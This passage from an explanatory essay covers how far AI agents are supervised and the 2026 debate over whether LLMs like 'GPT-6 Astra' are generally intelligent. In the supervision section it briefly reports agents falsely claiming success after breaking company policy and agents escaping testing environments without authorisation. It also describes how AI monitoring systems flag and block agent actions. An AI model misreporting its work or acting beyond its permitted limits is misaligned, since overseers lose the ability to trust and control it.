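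METR had access to staff, internal data and scores of unreleased models. But it had no comparison group working without AI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning. Owen (2026) asks a narrower question in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* and answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

### Supervision and failures that nobody sees

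People still shape much of the work credited to agents. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, people typically made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. An agent may therefore produce less at a company with few experts than at one with many.

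In its September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. This doesn't necessarily count against the agents, because a new employee would also ask questions during a day's work. It depends on whether the person supplied a missing fact or stopped the agent from pursuing a bad idea, and a count of interventions doesn't distinguish the two.

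Supervision only helps with errors that someone notices. An AI classifier that reads the record of a session could wrongly judge it a success, just as the agents in Ivanov's business tests reported success even after breaking company policy. The damage might appear months later, when nobody connects it with the agent.

The volume of work makes this worse. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 conversations a week for a further check, and that about 50 of the most urgent reach a human reviewer. Another system checks actions before agents take them. In August it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so a low rate of alarms is no evidence that the agents' ordinary work was correct.

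In 2026 agents also acted on outside systems without authorisation. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI that November, alleging that the company's agents had escaped their testing environments in at least 80 incidents. Such actions show that agents can act well beyond their assigned task and misjudge what they are allowed to do.

Errors in public AI work give some idea of what might go unnoticed in private work. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that a day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, and these manuscripts were public, whereas a flawed analysis inside a company may be read only by the person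 who asked an agent to write it to save time.

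## The dispute over whether these systems are generally intelligent

In February 2026, four researchers argued in *Nature* that LLMs already have general intelligence. Seven months later, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia said much the same about GPT-6 Astra. Many scientists and philosophers disagree, some because they read the evidence differently and others because they mean something else by "intelligence".

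### The argument from behaviour

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start by assuming that people, from ordinary children to Einstein, have general intelligence to varying degrees. We conclude this without looking inside their heads, because intelligence best explains what they say and how they solve problems. Chen and colleagues think the same standard should apply to machines.

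Chen and colleagues look for ability in many fields (breadth) and good performance in each (depth). Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the real people. The second is expert work, such as winning gold medals at mathematics olympiads and solving PhD-level problems. The third is revolutionary discovery. They think the best LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because almost no person would pass it.

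One weakness is that this evidence comes from several systems. GPT-4.5 did well in the conversations, but other models won the medals, so the results don't show that any one system is generally intelligent. A commenter in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, doubts that "an LLM" is even a definite thing, on the grounds that only a company's branding separates GPT-4 from GPT-5. But a set of weights running in a particular harness is definite enough to test. If one such system did well across a wide range of tasks, that would answer the first problem, and Astra has since gone a long way towards this, with high scores in mathematics, computer use and unfamiliar games.

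Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) counts ten objections that Chen and colleagues answer. The main ones are:

| Objection | Reply by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| LLMs only recombine their training data | They solve new, unpublished mathematics problems |
| They have no model of the world | A world model only requires being able to say what would happen if things were different |
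| They know only words | Language compresses human knowledge of the world, and LLMs can use it to help design experiments |
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent |
| They invent facts | People have false memories and state them confidently |
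| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year |

Whether general intelligence requires a body depends on how it is defined. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, notes that Chen and colleagues describe AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans, although their own description is based on humans. Controlling one's hands while cooking is arguably a cognitive task. No experiment can decide whether it counts as one, but if it does, current systems fall short. Astra failed most of the harder simulated robot tasks when it had to rely on the robot's sensors.

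Another commenter on the site, Will Conner, thinks general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the oracle comparison doesn't address this. Astra's play in the ARC-AGI-3 games partly answers him, because nobody tells the player what counts as winning and Astra worked it out for itself. But someone had told Astra to play, so a critic could still object that it hasn't formed goals without a user.

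The comparison with false memories is less convincing. On the same site, Elisa Freschi objects that LLMs make different kinds of mistakes from people, and another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge ends. On this view, the important question is whether a system can tell when it is likely to be wrong, which testers can measure. Astra recognised most of its failures on robot tasks, unlike the older agents in Ivanov's business tests. Physical failures are easier to notice than business ones, however, so this result weakens the objection but does not refute it.

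### Whether behaviour is enough

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, distinguishes what intelligence is from how anyone could tell that a system has it. The best-known replies to Chen and colleagues depend on this distinction.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, asks readers to imagine a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. A program that looked up its replies in the table would converse perfectly without being at all intelligent, so intelligence can't just be producing the right output. Maudlin accepts that we infer other people's intelligence from what they do, but we also know they have human brains and aren't secretly reading answers from a phone. An LLM has a very different history, so in Maudlin's view the same output is much weaker evidence of intelligence.

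Such a table couldn't exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin grants this but rightly says the example makes a conceptual point. Chen and colleagues, however, need only the weaker claim that behaviour is evidence of intelligence. The size of the table matters for that claim, because a system that fits in a data centre and handles new conversations can't be looking them all up. Maudlin adds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can handle new conversations without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent.

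Researchers can investigate what LLMs do instead. In September 2025, Quanta Magazine reported that they seemed to learn "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that sometimes contradict each other. A commenter on Leiter Reports cites studies that found more systematic procedures inside models, along with some negative results. If researchers could trace a model's success on new problems to general procedures, the case for Maudlin's doubts would be much weaker. They have traced success this way for some simple patterns, but not for something like a long proof. The simulators Astra wrote for its games are coherent models of the games' rules, but they don't show how its weights work.

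In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and LLMs aren't comparable black boxes. Our concept of intelligence comes from people, whose minds nobody fully understands, whereas engineers built LLMs and know that they work by predicting tokens. Vannacci argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do, so the explanation doesn't need to include intelligence.

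But token prediction explains less than the letter suggests. A model that proves a theorem and a model that can't add two long numbers both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain the difference between them. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

Vannacci would accept that a system is AGI if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour. It is hard to imagine an observation that would show this, because everything an LLM outputs follows from its weights, its input and some random numbers. A complete explanation of the brain would disqualify people in the same way, unless they count as intelligent by definition. The dispute with Vannacci is therefore mostly about what "general intelligence" means, and better test results won't settle it.

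Some critics make a more limited claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest call current AI systems "decoys" because researchers may mistake success at particular tasks for human-like thinking. Chen and colleagues could accept that warning, since they describe LLMs as an alien form of intelligence and don't claim that the models think as people do.

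### Whether the question has one answer

*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* article, objects to the question of whether these systems are generally intelligent. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so a system can have it in one sense and lack it in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also opposes ranking all minds on a single scale. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) treats both "intelligence" and "generality" as contested terms.

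*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that psychologists have a definition of general intelligence, but AI researchers have mostly ignored it. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and statisticians call the factor behind this pattern *g*. If AI systems' abilities were as closely correlated as people's are, there would be a good reason to use one word for them, which could refute the grab-bag objection.

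GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories on the scale Hendrycks and colleagues devised, which looks more like a collection of separate abilities than a single general one. But *g*, the general factor in intelligence, is a pattern of correlations across many individuals, so one model's scores can't show whether language models have such a factor. Newer models might improve at everything older models can do and still be unable to store long-term memories. A strong correlation between their other abilities would then justify speaking of a general factor, but it wouldn't show that the models were like people.

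Uneven results can also mislead in either direction. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the habit of concluding from a few failures that an ability is absent, and cites Apple's puzzle study as an example. Cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary among people too. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that better benchmark scores don't show that a system meets every requirement for general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't test them all. Both papers are right to caution against judging intelligence from performance on individual tasks.

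### Language as the way into every other task

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI arrived years ago. He and Peter Norvig said so in a 2023 essay, and he defended the view again in September 2026. George Musser reports his argument in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. An LLM is trained only to predict the next word, but to do this well it has to acquire a lot of knowledge about the world. Once it has mastered language, people can ask it to do anything they can describe, and it can call other software for tasks it does poorly. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete" for this reason.

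Musser notes that language doesn't play this role in people. Some people with brain damage can no longer use or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs are different because their language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated.

In March 2026, the best commercial models had an excellent command of language but failed completely on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of simple tasks that they could read about in text. Scores rose only with newer models and better ways of keeping the models' reasoning. This refutes the strong version of the claim, that mastering language is enough to do other tasks well.

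Agüera y Arcas can answer that generality is separate from skill, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task and the first LLMs were general despite being barely articulate. On that view, the March models were general but bad at games. This protects the claim but makes it much less informative, because a system could attempt every task, fail at nearly all of them and still count as AGI. It would be general in the sense that an LLM can serve as the controller for almost any agent, but an employer would still know little about whether it could do the job.

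### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Astra on 3 September 2026. He said that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to this model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. On 6 September, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

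Huang's statement is very weak evidence. The Next Web (2026) notes that the same post named the Nvidia chips used to train Astra, more than 100,000 of them, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre. Huang had also declared AGI achieved in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*), more than five months before Astra came out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

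In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, compares Astra with the many tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. These tests vary widely. Alan Turing's imitation game requires only conversation, while Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar home and make coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs people are paid to do, and the Lovelace Test requires it to create something that its designers can't explain from its design.

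Astra's results were strongest in mathematics. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. Even with tools, it scored only 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in dozens of subjects. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed abilities. The society also notes that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

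Its list includes ten tasks from Marcus and Miles Brundage, who wrote that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop the definition published by Hendrycks and colleagues and then turned to these harder tasks. Some of the tasks do sound closer to tests of superintelligence. But the accusation would be stronger if Astra met the earlier definition, and a model with fixed weights would presumably still do badly on that definition's tests of long-term memory.

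Experts who spoke to Australia's Information Age for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) were also unconvinced. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales is confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. He is probably right, but this counts against AGI only if general intelligence allows no such gaps. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks which people a system must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term".

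Brockman's claim was premature by the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Even in October, OpenAI's own agents failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But Brockman didn't say he was using the charter's definition. He may have meant a less demanding one, and his claim can't be checked until he says which definition he used.

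### Children, robots and sensory data

Yann LeCun bases much of his case against LLMs on what children and animals can do. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies have trained self-driving cars on vastly more driving. He argues that teenagers learn this quickly because they already have a good model of the physical world, learned from continuous sensory data, and that text can't provide one.

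IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports his comparison. A person would need half a million years to read the text used to train a modern LLM. A four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours but has taken in a comparable amount of data through the eyes. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, that amounts to roughly 115 trillion bytes, close to the 120 trillion bytes in a training set of 30 trillion tokens at four bytes each.

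Equal numbers of bytes don't mean equal amounts of knowledge, though. Most of what a child sees in one second is almost the same as in the second before, whereas a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation. Chen and colleagues make this point in their reply about language. Much intellectual work can also be done with text alone, such as proving a theorem, checking a contract or finding a fault in a program, and LLMs are at their best in this kind of work.

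A thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller shows where text might not be enough. An octopus taps a cable between two people on separate islands, learns the patterns in their messages and begins replying in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus doesn't know what to say because it has never encountered bears or sticks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says the octopus fails when a good answer depends on circumstances it can't observe.

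The argument applies better to a chatbot than to an agent. An agent can open a file, run a program or look at a picture from a camera, and then revise its answer. But it still can't observe what nobody has recorded. Law professors found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. Brian Leiter, who runs a philosophy blog, thinks this is because the models learn from written decisions, which leave out some of the reasons that decide a case.

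LeCun's strongest claim, that LLMs can't plan or build a world model, no longer fits the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro rivals specialised planning programs, and Astra has written working models of games it had never seen. His claim about the physical world has held up better. To refute it, an agent built on an LLM would have to do ordinary chores in an unfamiliar kitchen as reliably as a person, using cameras and touch. Astra's results in simulation are still far from that. If such robots appeared after training on huge amounts of video, LeCun could still say they proved him right about the data needed.

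### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, called for a different kind of system in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks the essence of intelligence is learning from the results of one's own actions. An LLM learns mainly to imitate what people have written. Its weights are fixed once it is in use, so it doesn't learn from unexpected events as an animal would.

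Sutton's point about imitation was already incomplete when he made it. Reasoning models also learn by reinforcement, for example from whether a program passes its tests, a result that no person wrote down. But this learning happens during training. On learning after training, the forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* is close to Sutton's view. It lists continual learning as one of six problems on which it says LLMs have made no progress. That claim is too sweeping, because the list also includes planning and reliability, where there clearly has been progress.

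The usual reply is that an agent can learn through its context window and its notes. Astra does this within a game, carrying rules from one level to the next. How well this works depends heavily on what the model writes down. ARC Prize found that when Astra had only its own notes, it scored 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort, far below its score at maximum effort. When the harness kept all of Astra's reasoning, the effort setting hardly mattered. Fixed weights therefore don't prevent learning over a few hours if the software preserves enough of what happened.

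A fair test of Sutton's claim would give an agent with fixed weights and a new employee the same job for a year, then compare how much each improved. The job would need to involve skills that are hard to put in a note, such as sensing which customers are likely to pay late. No such comparison exists yet. In the closest evidence, which is on a much smaller scale, Bechard's agent did slightly better on ServiceNow tasks after saving notes and scripts from earlier ones.

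People also disagree about whether lasting learning is necessary for general intelligence. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compares LLMs to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory, and doubts that such a deficit rules out general intelligence. This is a good reply to the claim that a system without lasting memory can't be intelligent at all. But these patients acquired their abilities by learning from experience, and most would struggle to start a new career. Sutton could say that they still have some of the results of intelligence but have lost part of the process.

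### Data, computing and creativity

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, who has worked on AGI since long before LLMs, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power to answer a simple question. He expects such a system to be more compact than a person, to have read far less and still to reason much better.

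Chen and colleagues have two answers. The chess example separates how good a player is from how long it took them to become that good. They also say that the comparison with children ignores billions of years of evolutionary "pre-training", which gave people useful instincts before they learned anything. But a human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so evolution can't have given babies anything like the contents of a training set. It could have given them a very good way of learning, which is what Bach thinks LLMs lack.

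The chess example works only if intelligence means what a system can do now. By Chollet's definition, the player who needed one year is more intelligent. So Bach and Chen could agree on every measurement and still reach different conclusions.

No model trained on only as many words as a person meets in a lifetime has matched today's best. One that did would show that this approach can be efficient. However, Astra has refuted a related objection, that LLMs can't learn new things from little experience, by learning the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people typically need. It used a lot of computing to do this, so Bach's complaint about power still applies.

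Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that an internal model had generated a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mathematicians had tried to solve it for decades, and there was a million-dollar prize for an answer. If the proof is correct, it would refute the broader claim that LLMs can only do what people can already do.

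The AGI Society rightly notes that a different, more capable model produced this proof, and that OpenAI used Astra to convert it into a computer-checkable form and verify it. The proof therefore doesn't refute what Goertzel said about Astra. But it does count against the view of a Leiter Reports commenter who, in February, saw no reason to expect that LLMs would ever produce original proofs. It also makes it much harder to defend the claim that LLMs can only recombine what they have read, unless "recombine" is defined broadly enough to include most of what mathematicians do.

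It is harder to say whether the proof was creative. Mathematicians value some proofs because they introduce an idea that changes how others work, and some because they push known methods further than anyone thought possible. In February, researchers who had produced AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős described the problems as "low-hanging fruit" that the right expert could easily have solved, which nobody could say of Navier–Stokes. But if Goertzel means inventing a new field or style of art, he is asking for something few people ever achieve, which is why Chen and colleagues place such discoveries in their third tier.

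### Work that can be checked and work that can't

A program can check the answer in mathematical proofs and computer games, but often can't in office work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a program can check and on open-ended ones. They published the essay in November, after the claims about Astra, and take a position between the two camps. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

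*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued against treating AI as something like a separate species and compared it to electricity and the internet. The November essay argues that how fast AI changes society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. If so, a company deciding what to do with an agent may learn more from the kind of task and the consequences of a mistake than from whether the agent is AGI.

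It is an empirical claim that models do worse on judgement tasks than on checkable ones and that this gap is growing. METR's update of 20 November supports the first part, since models did poorly on its judgement tasks while progress on checkable ones continued. It is less clear that the gap is growing, because newer models had also improved at one of the judgement tasks, and nobody has measured both kinds of work on the same scale. Models would refute the claim if they matched experts on judgement tasks that their developers hadn't trained them for, with other experts marking the answers blind.

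Chen and colleagues could accept such a gap, since people's abilities are also uneven and many people have poor judgement. However, most employers would hesitate to call a system generally intelligent if it could solve a problem about fluids that had stumped mathematicians for decades but couldn't tell which of two research proposals was worth funding.
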